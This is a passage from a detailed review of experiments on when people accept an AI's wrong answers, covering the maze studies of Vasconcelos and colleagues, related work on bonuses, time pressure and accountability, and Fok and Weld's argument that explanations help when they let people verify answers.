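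Vasconcelos and colleagues compared this group with the 170 people from Study 1 who had seen the red line. Overreliance was lower with the line in medium mazes (−1.63, interval −2.78 to −0.559) and in hard ones (−1.632, interval −2.570 to −0.694). In both, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about five times as high with written directions. The researchers recruited the second group separately, so participants were not randomly assigned to a format. Differences between the groups could explain some of the effect, but an effect this large probably has more to do with the format.

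Written directions did no better than the AI's suggestion alone at any maze size. This is the best evidence in the three studies that giving people the information they need is not enough to reduce overreliance. It fits the framework well, because following the directions through a large maze may take nearly as much work as solving it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also use this comparison to argue against the bias reading, which holds that people take any explanation as a sign of competence. If that were so, written directions should have increased overreliance, and they found no increase. Their conclusion is reasonable for hard mazes, but their estimates leave more doubt for medium mazes. There, the line reduced the log-odds of overreliance by 0.92 compared with no explanation and by 1.63 compared with written directions, which would put written directions about 0.7 above no explanation.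 Overreliance would then be roughly 33% with written directions and 20% with no explanation. These estimates come from separate models, so the subtraction is approximate, but some increase is quite possible.

### Marking the error

In Study 3, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested how far an explanation could reduce overreliance if it made errors as obvious as possible. They used only hard mazes and added two versions of the red line, one that stopped where it met a wall and one that continued but turned blue after the wall. Sixteen new participants saw the first version and 15 saw the second, and the researchers compared both groups with the hard-maze groups from the first two studies.

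| Explanation in hard mazes | People | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 67% |
| Written directions | 85 | about 64% |
| Red line through the wall | 85 | about 24% |
| Line that stops at the wall | 16 | about 7% |
| Line that turns blue after the wall | 15 | 0% |

Vasconcelos and colleagues observed the rate shown for the blue line. The three approximate rates were calculated by applying the differences they estimated in Study 3 to the 67% from Study 1, which is why the red line is 24% here and 27% in the earlier table.

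The two new rates are very uncertain; the interval for the line that stopped at the wall runs from about 1% to 35%. The study did not establish that this line worked better than the ordinary red one (a difference of 1.479, with an interval from −0.490 to 3.60).

With the blue line, 15 people saw three wrong suggestions each and accepted none of the 45. Even if 18% of people would accept at least one such suggestion, a sample of 15 would include none of them about one time in twenty. The estimated difference between the blue line and no explanation is 41.698, with an interval from 5.055 to 153.76. When nobody in a group accepts a wrong answer, the data cannot determine a finite estimate in a logistic model, so the size of this estimate has no practical meaning. The scale cannot be percentage points, because the interval extends past 100 and two rates cannot differ by more than that.

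Vasconcelos and colleagues call Study 3 exploratory and did not preregister hypotheses for it, although they had for the first two studies. They conclude that people are unlikely to agree with an AI when they know it is wrong, which is a much weaker claim than the framework makes. After practising with feedback, participants could have learned that blue meant an error and relied on the colour alone, without looking at the maze or weighing the effort of checking.

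Such an alarm also requires a system that has already located the AI's error. The researchers knew where the errors were because they had designed them. A real maze-solving program that could detect its path crossing a wall would normally look for another path instead of showing the bad one in blue. The plain red line only requires the system to show the path it took. But every wrong answer in these studies came with an explanation that contained a visible flaw, and Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real systems do not provide such ideal explanations.

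The three studies also share participants. Their samples of 340, 340 and 286 add up to 966, but they contain only 541 different people. (The total of 731 for all five studies counts each person once.) The 85 people who saw the red line in hard mazes appear in all three. If they were unusually careful, the red line would seem more effective than it is in every comparison. The fourth study, which varied pay, makes this less likely, because the red line again reduced overreliance in hard mazes among 114 new people.

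### Difficulty in other tasks

Before turning to mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues registered two similar studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia articles. Easy questions came with one paragraph of text and hard questions with five. The explanation highlighted the passage containing the AI's answer. The expected effects did not appear. The researchers stopped both studies well before reaching the planned number of participants and did not report the values.

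They think five paragraphs were not much harder than one because people could skim for key words. Among participants given the long text without an explanation, at least 7 of 17 in the first study and 17 of 57 in the second described skimming, scanning or searching. They also say they had misunderstood what their framework implied for easy tasks. They first thought explanations would add to the effort of those tasks, and later concluded that explanations would only fail to reduce it.

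Both points are plausible, but the researchers made them after seeing the results. Since they stopped the studies early, the lack of an effect is only weak evidence against the framework. The maze experiments came after these attempts, which used a task much closer to what people do with AI systems. A longer text takes more effort to solve only if readers have to work through it, so an experimenter can overestimate how much difficulty the added length creates.

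According to Raees and Papangelis, researchers who measure appropriate reliance often ignore task difficulty. More recent projects have begun to vary it. *AI, Complexity, and Explanations*, a trial registered by economists at the RWI – Leibniz Institute for Economic Research and Ruhr University Bochum, is designed to estimate how task complexity and explanations each affect people's acceptance of AI decisions. Participants will have a financial incentive, unlike those in the first three maze studies. The registry lists the trial as in development, with a start date of December 2025 and an end date of December 2030.

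*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) uses artificial agents instead of people. As tasks became harder, the agents' overreliance rose from about 0.02 to 0.38. On hard tasks, giving them a better AI reduced it to 0.16. The rise with difficulty resembles the maze results but does not replicate them, because the simulated agents follow rules that their designers chose.

The simulation is more useful for showing how poorly an overreliance rate reflects the harm done by deferring to an AI. It also measured regret, which is how much the agents lost by misjudging when to rely on the AI. Among the combinations it compared, regret was highest (0.441) for hard tasks with a good AI, although the overreliance rate was only 0.119. With a poor AI, overreliance on hard tasks was higher, at 0.280, but regret was only 0.167 because the agents would have done badly alone too.

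### Willingness or ability

The maze studies have a more basic ambiguity, because a red line could reduce overreliance in two ways. It makes checking less work, so more people may be willing to check. It also makes the error easier to find, so people who check are more likely to succeed. The framework is mainly about willingness to check.

Suppose that people who do not find an error accept the AI's answer. The share of wrong answers they reject is then the share of cases they check, multiplied by the chance that a check finds the error. Here are two invented explanations of the result for hard mazes:

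| | Cases checked | Errors found when checking | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If willingness changes** | | | |
| No explanation | 37% | 90% | 67% |
| Red line | 81% | 90% | 27% |
| **If ability changes** | | | |
| No explanation | 90% | 37% | 67% |
| Red line | 90% | 81% | 27% |

The overreliance rates are the same in both cases. In the first, most people without an explanation choose to defer to the AI. In the second, nearly everyone tries to solve the maze, but most get lost and take the AI's exit. The second group did not choose to save effort, so telling them to try harder would do little good.

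The other two studies also have trouble separating people's willingness to check from their ability to check. People may ignore written directions because following them is tedious, or they may follow them, lose their place and miss the wall. A line that turns blue takes less work to check and is almost impossible to misread. In practice, willingness and ability probably change together, because people have more reason to look for an error if they think they would find it.

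Records of what people did during the test would help to distinguish those who deferred to the AI from those who tried and failed. Someone who defers should answer a hard maze within seconds, while someone who tries and fails should take much longer. Vasconcelos and colleagues asked participants how they had used the AI, with options that included verifying its suggestion and always choosing it, but they do not report those answers for the maze studies or how long people spent on each maze.

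Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, distinguish *task complexity*, the amount of work needed to reach an answer, from *decision difficulty*, which arises when more than one answer is plausible. Maze experiments vary task complexity, since even a big maze has one right exit that anyone patient enough can find. Extra effort does little to overcome decision difficulty. Zhang and colleagues wanted to study this second kind, which they consider closer to medical diagnosis or judging whether a borrower will repay.

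The researchers showed 34 people pictures of objects such as boats, dogs and aeroplanes, blurred by different amounts of noise. Participants had six seconds to choose among four labels. They then saw the AI's label and chose again. In half of the experiment, the AI's label came with a heat map marking the parts of the picture that most influenced the AI. As in the mazes, the AI was right 80% of the time. The researchers used electrical activity in each person's brain to estimate how hard each decision was for that person, because the same picture can be easy for one person and hard for another.

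When mental workload was low, people relied on the AI appropriately, and person and AI together did better than either alone. When it was high, people accepted many more of the AI's errors, and the advantage of working together disappeared. The heat maps made no significant difference at either workload level. With 34 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and the time limit left participants little time for extra effort. Still, one would expect this result if ability matters. A heat map can show that the AI used the middle of a blurred shape, but it does not help a person see whether the shape is a boat or an aeroplane.

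In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues found the reverse of the maze pattern. Explanations reduced overreliance for easy decisions but not for hard ones. So difficulty alone does not determine whether an explanation will help. In the mazes, the red line let people check an answer they might not have found themselves, and many explanations do not make that possible.

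Changing the reward is a cleaner test of willingness, because a bonus makes people more eager to find the right exit without making the walls easier to see.

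## Experiments that vary rewards, penalties and time

Someone who accepts a wrong exit when a right answer pays 1 cent, but rejects a similar one when it pays 50 cents, could have found the first error too. Varying the pay doesn't fully separate effort from ability, though, because people who can earn more may start again after losing their way and so solve mazes they would otherwise have failed.

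If pay affected overreliance, that would be evidence against only a strict version of the view that overreliance comes from cognitive bias. Buçinca and colleagues hold that people fall back on fast thinking partly because slow thinking is unpleasant. If so, money could give them a reason to slow down.

### A bonus for each correct maze

In their fourth study, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people for each hard maze they got right. Half saw only the AI's suggestion and half also saw the red line. Everyone did one block of mazes at 1 cent per right answer and another at 50 cents, in random order. The researchers gave each person both rates because people judge a sum of money against a reference point. To split the mazes evenly, they added one with a wrong suggestion to the usual 15, so the AI was wrong on four of 16 mazes, an accuracy of 75%.

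Overreliance was 0.93 lower (interval 0.414 to 1.46) when a right answer paid 50 cents than when it paid 1 cent. These studies almost certainly use a log-odds scale, which would make the odds of accepting a wrong answer about 2.5 times as high at 1 cent as at 50. A group that accepted 67% of wrong answers at 1 cent would then accept about 45% at 50 cents. The red line showing the path had a larger effect than the fiftyfold increase in pay. It lowered overreliance by 2.47 (interval 1.72 to 3.36), which would make the odds about 12 times as high without the line.

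At 50 cents per maze, the high bonus could total $4 over eight mazes, as much as people in the other maze studies earned for the whole session. But careful checking would have added much less. If two of the eight suggestions were wrong, someone who accepted all of them would still have earned $3.

There was no group without a bonus, so the result doesn't show whether 50 cents raised people's effort or 1 cent lowered it. People may feel that 1 cent is hardly worth the trouble, especially if they have just been earning 50.

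Vasconcelos and colleagues did not test whether the bonus works better when people have an explanation. They analyzed the bonus and the red line in separate models, each of which left out the other factor. The bonus estimate of 0.93 is therefore an average over people with and without the line, and could come mostly from one group.

The cost account raises this question but does not settle it. Suppose tracing the line takes effort worth 3 cents and solving the maze takes effort worth 20 cents. Someone who rules out the AI's exit and then guesses gains a third of the bonus, on average, in the quarter of mazes where the AI is wrong. Checking is then worth less than a tenth of a cent with the low bonus and about 4 cents with the high one. The higher bonus would persuade people with the line to check, but people without it would still defer. But if pride or enjoyment already leads people to trace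 the line for a 1-cent bonus, a higher bonus can add little checking in that group and might add more among people without the line.

The line's effect was 1.74 in Study 1, which had no bonus, and 2.47 in this study. The larger effect in this study might mean that pay and explanations reinforce each other, but the evidence is weak because the difference of 0.73 has a rough interval from −0.5 to 2.0 and the two studies used different people.

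### How much pay people give up for an explanation

The fifth study measured how much people value an explanation by testing how much pay they would give up to have one. Vasconcelos and colleagues adapted a psychology method called *cognitive effort discounting*, in which people choose repeatedly between a harder task with fixed pay and an easier one with lower pay. The easier task's pay changes after each choice until the two options seem about equally attractive. The pay that someone gives up for the easier task at that point measures how much they value the effort it saves.

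There were 76 participants, in two groups of 38. One group used red lines in easy and in medium mazes. The other used only medium mazes, with red lines from one AI and written directions from another. In each condition, the procedure was as follows:

1. The participant did two mazes with the AI's suggestion alone, and then ten with an explanation.
2. For the next maze, the participant chose between 100 credits without the explanation and 50 credits with it. A right answer earned the credits.
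3. The offer for the option with an explanation changed according to the choice, while the other stayed at 100.
4. After five such choices, the researchers subtracted the final offer from 100. Someone who ended at 70 credits, for example, valued the explanation at 30.

People gave up 16.96 more credits for the red line in medium mazes than in easy ones (interval 5.22 to 28.7). In medium mazes, they gave up 18.61 more credits for the red line than for written directions (interval 9.51 to 27.79). Both results support the framework's predictions, but three details of the method affect how to interpret them.

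First, Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the alternative that people were turning down in two ways. In one place it is doing the maze with the AI's suggestion but no explanation, and in another it is doing the maze alone. If the alternative included the suggestion, the credits measure the value of the explanation. But someone who planned to defer would then always take the 100 credits, since accepting a suggestion without an explanation takes no effort, and the method would record almost no value for the explanation. If the alternative was working alone, the credits also include the value of the AI's answer, and someone might give up pay just to be able to copy it. This ambiguity affects the comparison between the two formats less, because the alternative was the same for both.

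A credit was also worth more in medium mazes, where 100 credits paid 10 cents, than in easy ones, where they paid 5. If a red line saves someone 2 cents' worth of effort in either maze, that person should give up 20 credits for it in the medium maze and 40 in the easy one. The unequal rates therefore worked against the result the researchers predicted and found, unless participants thought only in credits. The sums were small in any case, since the difference of 18.61 credits between the red line and written directions was worth less than 2 cents.

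The third detail is the rule for changing the offer. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe it as equivalent to a binary search, which halves the range of possible values after each choice, but their printed formula works differently. After someone chooses the harder option, the next offer is halfway between the current offer and 100. After someone chooses the easier option, it is halfway between the current and previous offers, even when the previous offer was higher.

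If a person chooses the harder option once and then the easier one twice, the offer for the easier option goes from 50 credits to 75, then to 62.5, then to 68.75. The last change raises the offer even though the person has just accepted 62.5 credits, whereas a binary search would lower it to 56.25.

Here is what each rule would record for four imaginary people who choose consistently:

| Lowest offer the person accepts | True value of the explanation | Value from a binary search | Value from the printed rule |
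|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 89.1 | 67.2 |
| 30 | 70 | 70.3 | 51.6 |
| 60 | 40 | 39.1 | 32.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 10.9 | 7.8 |

The direction of the results is more trustworthy than their size. Under the printed rule, even someone who took the explanation at every price would end with an offer of 32.8, so no recorded value could exceed 67.2. The formula may be a misprint, but if the software did follow it, the true differences are probably larger than 17 and 19 credits.

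Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is a strategic decision. The fifth study doesn't show this directly, because it measured what people would pay for an explanation, not whether they accepted wrong answers. People can value an explanation even when it doesn't reduce overreliance. They valued the line in medium mazes, where Study 1 had found no clear reduction in overreliance. Some of them may have been able to solve the maze anyway and valued the line because it saved them work.

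### Bonuses and penalties in other tasks

An experiment published in 2008 by the psychologists Neta Ezer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers varied the cost of an error and the cost of a check separately. Sixteen people aged 18 to 28 and sixteen aged 65 to 74 did a counting task with an imperfect decision aid. The researchers classed people as relying on the aid only if they agreed with it without counting by hand. This comes closer to measuring deference than anything in the maze studies.

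People relied on the aid less as the cost of errors rose, as the cost account predicts. But the published abstract reports that they relied on it more when the cost of checking was lower, the opposite of what the account predicts. This may be a wording error. If not, it is evidence against the account's central claim, though from only 32 people. Older adults responded less than younger adults to changes in cost, and participants tended to rely on the aid too little.

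Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested a penalty as well as a reward. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, choosing ones that their AI nearly always got wrong. Participants could answer or say that they didn't know. When there were stakes, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents and "I don't know" left the payment unchanged. One experiment had 812 participants. Another, with 843, reminded people of the stakes before every question.

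| | First experiment, no stakes | First experiment, stakes | Second experiment, no stakes | Second experiment, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for AI advice, out of 6 | 5.44 | 4.93 | 5.27 | 4.53 |
| Right answers with AI available | 10% | 17% | 11% | 16% |
| Right answers without AI | 28% | 33% | 28% | 27% |
| "I don't know" with AI available | 1% | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| "I don't know" without AI | 17% | 21% | 32% | 41% |

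Stakes made people ask for advice less often and get more answers right, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI to ask. In a further experiment with 853 people, the advice appeared automatically, and stakes raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of stakes on saying "I don't know", but they found no significant interaction in any of the three experiments.

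The penalty did so little partly because participants were confident in their answers, and a penalty encourages caution only in people who think they may be wrong. In the first experiment, participants who had both the AI and the stakes rated their confidence at 73.5 on average. Read as a percentage chance of being right, that gives an expected gain of 4.7 cents for answering, so they seemed to have no reason to hold back. In fact, 17% of answers were right and about 81% were wrong, so they lost about 6.4 cents per question. The questions were also hard to check from memory, so even someone who doubted the AI had few ways to find the right answer.

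Bonuses combined with feedback also had a limited effect on reasoning problems. *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people, using problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer and secretly varying whether the AI assistant was right. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. In the third, Shaw and Nave paid people for each right answer and told them how they had done. This changed overall performance, but a faulty assistant still lowered accuracy. The experiment cannot separate the effects of pay and feedback because it introduced them together.

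In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus did not detectably change how accurately raters checked facts in AI output. Without assistance, they were right 67.3% of the time with no bonus and 68.9% with one (p = .302). Among raters who had AI assistance, accuracy was slightly but not significantly lower with a bonus. Showing search results and evidence improved accuracy when there was no bonus. When there was a bonus, accuracy was 72.4% with this help and 68.9% without it, which was not a significant difference. The raters may already have been trying about as hard as they could, in which case a bonus could do little to improve their accuracy.

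These four experiments, like the maze study, rewarded right answers. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes a bonus for people who solved a task themselves instead of taking the AI's advice, which is closer to paying people to check. Reliance on the AI fell from 0.505 with no bonus to 0.130 with a fixed bonus, and to 0.199 with a bonus that varied with the AI's confidence. People relied on the AI less in cases where humans tend to do better, which was the purpose of the bonus.

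Participants also relied on the AI less where it tends to do better. Reliance there fell from 0.734 to 0.297 with the fixed bonus and to 0.523 with the varying one. Some participants admitted that they solved tasks only for the money, even when they agreed with the AI. Such a bonus makes working alone more attractive even when the AI is likely to be right. Tying it to the AI's confidence made the drop smaller, but an employer who does this needs that confidence to be lower when the AI is more likely to be wrong.

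### Time pressure

Under a deadline, each minute spent checking one case leaves less time for the others. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked people to choose medicines for sick aliens by applying a list of rules to their symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It also named an intermediate symptom that led to its choice, and people could check that symptom against the rules. The researchers counted agreement with a wrong or inferior recommendation as overreliance.

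Timed participants saw two clocks, one for the whole session and one that counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each alien. They could go over the 60 seconds without penalty. In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clocks. Among those who saw the AI's advice before answering, overreliance was 0.51 without the clocks and 0.56 with them, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.13).

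People who had worked under time pressure kept up a similar pace after it ended, which made the timed and untimed conditions harder to compare. An account based only on costs would not predict this. Perhaps people had learned a quicker way of working and saw no reason to give it up.

In a second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues gave 316 people either clocks throughout or none. For those who saw the advice first, the results were:

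| | No time pressure | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Seconds per alien | 76 | 41 |
| Accuracy score | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The rise in overreliance was significant (p = 0.008) and fits both the cost account and the bias account. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people anchor on the AI's recommendation and have less time to move away from it. Everyone who had the AI also had its explanation, so the experiment does not show whether an easily checked explanation reduces overreliance when people are in a hurry.

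The group under time pressure accepted more of the AI's errors, but it may still have done more good if leaving aliens untreated also harms them. At these speeds, a person with AI help would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes under time pressure and 16 without time pressure, and accuracy fell by only three points. Without AI help, time pressure lowered accuracy from 0.66 to 0.51.

Time pressure can also reduce reliance on AI. Swaroop and colleagues describe earlier work by Cao and colleagues, in which people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. The quickest option at that point is to keep one's own answer, and people usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to revise.

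### Accountability

For professionals, the penalty for an error is often having to answer for it. Researchers tested this kind of pressure on people using automated aids in simulated cockpits long before the recent work on AI explanations. In the sort of task they used, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and gauges. Some students also had an automated aid that told them when to respond, and they knew that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

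The aid gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. They could check an instruction by looking at another part of the same screen. This fits poorly with the idea that people overrely on aids because checking takes effort, although the joystick task needed constant attention and the students, who took part for course credit, had little to lose from an error.

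If low stakes were the reason for overreliance, making people accountable for their performance should reduce it. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, found less automation bias among people who saw themselves as accountable. In a later thesis, Wilkins cites an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) as evidence that accountability improves performance.

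In contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation bias* that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in a flight simulator. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but the experiment didn't randomly assign that feeling, so careful pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Pilots may also have already felt so responsible that an experimenter's instructions couldn't add much.

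In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to tell friends from enemies in simulated combat. Students whose decision aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their decisions. A weaker appeal to responsibility, reminding users that the final decision was theirs, did not help in a hiring task, according to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*. Such a reminder changes little if nobody will later ask users to justify their choices.

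### From small bonuses to costly errors

Vasconcelos and colleagues use money to represent stakes of all kinds, but note that people may react differently to a possible loss than to a possible gain. The experiments with bonuses and penalties show that a personal stake can change how much people rely on an AI, but they are much weaker evidence that people will check carefully whenever an error would be serious.

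One reason is that the AI was wrong in a quarter of the mazes in the fourth maze study, so people had a good chance of gaining from a check. If an AI is wrong once in 100 cases, a right answer has to pay $12.50 for a check to be worth as much as it was in the mazes at 50 cents per right answer.

A bonus for accuracy also requires someone to know the right answer. The experimenters knew it for every maze and film question, so they could pay people for getting it right. A hospital or a bank may learn months later that a decision was wrong, or never learn it. If a loan officer rejects an AI's advice to lend, the loan isn't made and nobody knows whether the borrower would have repaid, so the bank can't reward the officer for rejecting bad advice. Employers could pay for time spent checking instead, but the results of *When Thinking Pays Off* suggest that people may then do extra work even where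 the AI is more accurate than they are.

The people in these experiments lost their own money when they were wrong, whereas a judge's or a doctor's mistakes mostly harm someone else. Of the pressures tested, accountability comes closest to what these professionals feel, and it made no significant difference to the pilots.

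## When an explanation gives people something they can check

A bonus can make people look harder for an error, but that helps only if they would recognise the error when they saw it. A loan officer who studies an application all afternoon still cannot know whether the borrower will repay. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks allow no easy check, whatever form the explanation takes. If they are right, many explanations failed for reasons that have little to do with how hard people were willing to try.

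Fok and Weld's theory covers only decisions about single cases. An explanation that doesn't help with those decisions may still help an engineer find a fault in the model. Fok and Weld count an explanation as successful only if it leads to complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. An explanation that only brings people closer to the performance of a superior AI therefore doesn't count as a success.

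### Hard to find, quick to check

Computer scientists use the word *certificate* for evidence that makes an answer quick to check. One example involves deciding whether three colours are enough to colour every point in a network so that no two connected points match. No known method is quick for every large network, and the search time can grow exponentially with the number of points. But anyone with a finished colouring can check it by looking at each connection once. Fok and Weld compare this to a maze with a marked path, where checking takes time proportional to the path's length.

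The comparison is loose because mazes are easy for computers. A program that keeps track of where it has been needs to visit each cell only once, so even a 50×50 maze takes at most 2,500 steps. The theory concerns how hard the tasks are for people, and the gap between finding a path and checking one is much wider for them because they lose their place and forget which dead ends they have tried.

A certificate can let people check an answer without describing how anyone found it. Fok and Weld think *faithfulness*, how accurately an explanation describes the AI's actual reasoning, matters little for a single decision. If an AI picked an exit by some obscure method and a second program drew a legal path to it, the path would be just as good a check. The complete list of weights in a large linear model is perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to check an answer. Fok and Weld accept that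 faithful explanations may help people learn over time what an AI is good at.

Psychologists had a similar idea decades earlier. In 1980, Patrick Laughlin and John Adamopoulos described problems whose answers are *demonstrable*, such as mathematical puzzles. When a group works on one of these, a single member who finds the answer can convince the rest. This requires four things:

- The group shares a system of words or mathematics.
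- It has enough information to reach a solution.
- The members who cannot solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution.
- The member who has solved it has the ability, motivation and time to show the others.

Fok and Weld compare the AI to the group member who has the answer. Questions of judgement, such as whether to approve a loan, may have no demonstrably correct answer, so a group can only try to agree.

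### Checks that work in one direction

In Fok and Weld's version of the maze task, the AI says whether any path connects the entrance to the exit. A legal path proves that the answer is yes, but an illegal one does not prove that it is no, because there may be another route. Likewise, in the colouring problem, a valid colouring shows that three colours are enough, but a faulty one does not show whether a valid one exists.

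A real program might name the right exit from a maze but draw a bad path to it. Someone who saw the flaw might then reject a correct answer. Even someone who avoided that mistake would have to solve the maze from scratch, so the explanation would have saved no work. The experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues avoided this problem by design, because a red line that crossed a wall always meant a wrong exit.

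When an explanation lets people check only one of the AI's possible answers, a different explanation can sometimes let them check the other. For example, a marked path lets people check that a printed maze can be solved. If no path exists, an unbroken stretch of wall must separate the entrance from the exit, and the AI could mark that wall instead.

Fok and Weld also imagine asking an AI which of a maze's three exits has the shortest route from the start. The AI names one and draws a path to it. A person can confirm that the path is legal and count its steps, but would still have to search for shorter routes to the other two exits. Fok and Weld conjecture that this explanation would not produce complementary performance, but that showing the shortest path to each exit would, because the person could compare them. They did not test either conjecture.

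The second one depends on the three paths being the shortest. A legal path shows only that an exit is at most that far away. If the AI chose the wrong exit because it had overlooked a shortcut to another, it would also draw the longer route to that other exit, and the comparison would seem to confirm its mistake. People could use the three paths to catch an error in comparing the routes, but the paths wouldn't reveal a shorter route that the AI had missed.

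An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't fully settle the question. Fok and Weld expect that a line showing 90% of the route to an exit would still help, since the person would only have to find the rest.

Even with a perfect check, people learn only which answers to discard, and they still have to solve those cases themselves. In Fok and Weld's image task, the AI is wrong in 90% of cases, so perfect checking raises the accuracy of two imaginary people, Avery and Blake, only from 80% to 82% and from 50% to 55%. If the AI were right 80% of the time, the same check would bring them to 96% and 90%.

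### A quoted passage and a highlighted review

Fok and Weld use highlighted text to show that one style of explanation can work for one question and fail for another. Suppose someone asks where Albert Einstein was born. The AI answers Ulm and highlights the words in a biographical article that give his birthplace. If the reader trusts the article, those words settle the matter and the rest of the article is irrelevant. (Whether the source deserves that trust is a separate question, and a pressing one when a language model supplies it.)

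Now suppose the question is whether a film review is positive. The review praises the special effects, then complains about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. An AI that wrongly classifies it as positive can highlight real praise. A person has to read the rest to discover that the praise is not the reviewer's verdict, which amounts to doing the task. No excerpt can prove the verdict because it depends on the whole text, unlike a birthplace, which appears in one sentence.

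Most explanations in this field, like the highlighted review, show how much each word, figure or part of an image contributed to the AI's answer. Researchers call this *feature importance*. Occasionally this exposes an obvious fault, as when a system that diagnoses lung cancer highlights a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think such cases are rare, because an AI often reaches a wrong answer for reasons that look credible.

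In some tasks, people could not verify the AI's answer even if they knew everything about the case. For example, whether a defendant will commit another crime depends partly on events that have not happened yet. An explanation might help a judge decide whether the AI's estimate is reasonable, but the judge cannot confirm the prediction from the case file.

### Twenty-nine tests and their labels

The evidence for the theory is Fok and Weld's table of 29 tests from 25 papers. For each test, they record whether the explanation let people verify the answer and whether the person and the AI achieved complementary performance.

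| Tests | Allowed checking | Complementary performance | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Marked paths in mazes; written rationales for trivia and Wikipedia questions; interactive rationales for two sets of multiple-choice questions |
| 3 | No | Yes, but also without explanations | Highlighted words in reviews; written arguments about LSAT questions; similar images |
| 21 | No | No | Feature importance in 17 tests; written rationales in two; maps of important image areas in two |

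Fok and Weld's labels match the results perfectly, but they chose the labels knowing how each study had turned out. If five "yes" labels were assigned at random, the chance that they would fall on exactly the five clear successes would be about 1 in 119,000. Fok and Weld define verification as determining whether an answer is correct, and they give no procedure that a second reader could use to label a doubtful case.

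Some of Fok and Weld's labels are doubtful. Two of their entries concern multiple-choice questions about long texts. They recorded that the written rationales in the study by Parrish and colleagues did not allow checking, but that the interactive ones in the study by Bowman and colleagues did. Both labels are defensible, since someone who can ask follow-up questions may be able to draw out the relevant evidence. But the opposite labels would have been just as easy to defend if the results had been reversed.

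None of the five successes used feature importance, four involved answering questions, and two let people interact with the AI. Any of these could also have contributed to the results. A stronger test would be to have people who had not seen the results label the explanations, or to measure how quickly and accurately participants can tell right answers from wrong ones with each explanation. The comparison of red lines with written directions comes closer to such a test, because Vasconcelos and colleagues changed the explanation themselves and predicted the effect beforehand.

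### A reply from decision theory

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reject the claim that explanations have to be verifiable. They begin with an ideal decision-maker who has all the information about a case and knows how it relates to the outcome. A program computes the explanation from the case and the AI's answer, so the explanation gives this decision-maker no new information. An explanation can help only people who fail to get everything they could from the case.

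They then estimate how much an explanation could add to the decisions people make without it. To see how well this predicts results, they reanalysed two studies from Fok and Weld's table, one on fake hotel reviews and one on Bansal and colleagues' beer and book reviews. These are the changes in accuracy when people had an explanation:

| Task and explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
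| Hotel reviews, important words highlighted | +10 points | 7 to 13 |
| Hotel reviews, similar examples | +8 points | 4 to 11 |
| Hotel reviews, random words highlighted | +7 points | 3 to 10 |
| Book reviews, four kinds of explanation | 0 to +1 point | |
| Beer reviews, four kinds of explanation | −2 to 0 points | |

People who judged the hotel reviews without explanations did poorly, so they had plenty of room to improve. On the beer and book reviews, people's own decisions already reflected almost everything in the explanations. Guo and colleagues conclude that researchers could have foreseen the disappointing result by first testing people without explanations. But they reached this conclusion after seeing the result, and it still needs to be tested on a new experiment.

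The hotel review results are weak evidence against Fok and Weld's argument, because the AI alone did much better than people using it. Highlighting random words gives no information about whether a review is fake. The 7-point gain probably came from people following a more accurate AI more often, which is the kind of improvement Fok and Weld set out to exclude.

Guo and colleagues argue more convincingly that information about the AI can help without proving anything about its answer. If people learn that a system is unreliable, they may make better use of their own knowledge. So Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help *only* through verification is too strong.

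The new measures could also be used to sort explanations without looking at the results, which the table does not allow. But they measure only how much information an explanation contains, not how much effort it takes to use. A red line through a maze and written directions contain the same information, yet people accepted far more wrong exits with the directions.

### Ambiguous biographies

Whether people can check an answer also depends on the case. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues asked people to guess from short biographies whether someone was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. They wanted to vary decision difficulty, which comes from having several plausible answers, without varying task complexity. A four-sentence biography is quick to read but may fit two professions equally well.

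Each biography's difficulty score measured how much people disagreed when they classified it without AI. A biography scored 0 if everyone chose the same profession and 1 if the answers were spread evenly over all five. If 90% of people agreed, the score was 0.125, and if 60% agreed, it was 0.5. The score didn't depend on whether the most common answer was right, so a biography that nearly everyone misclassified in the same way would count as easy.

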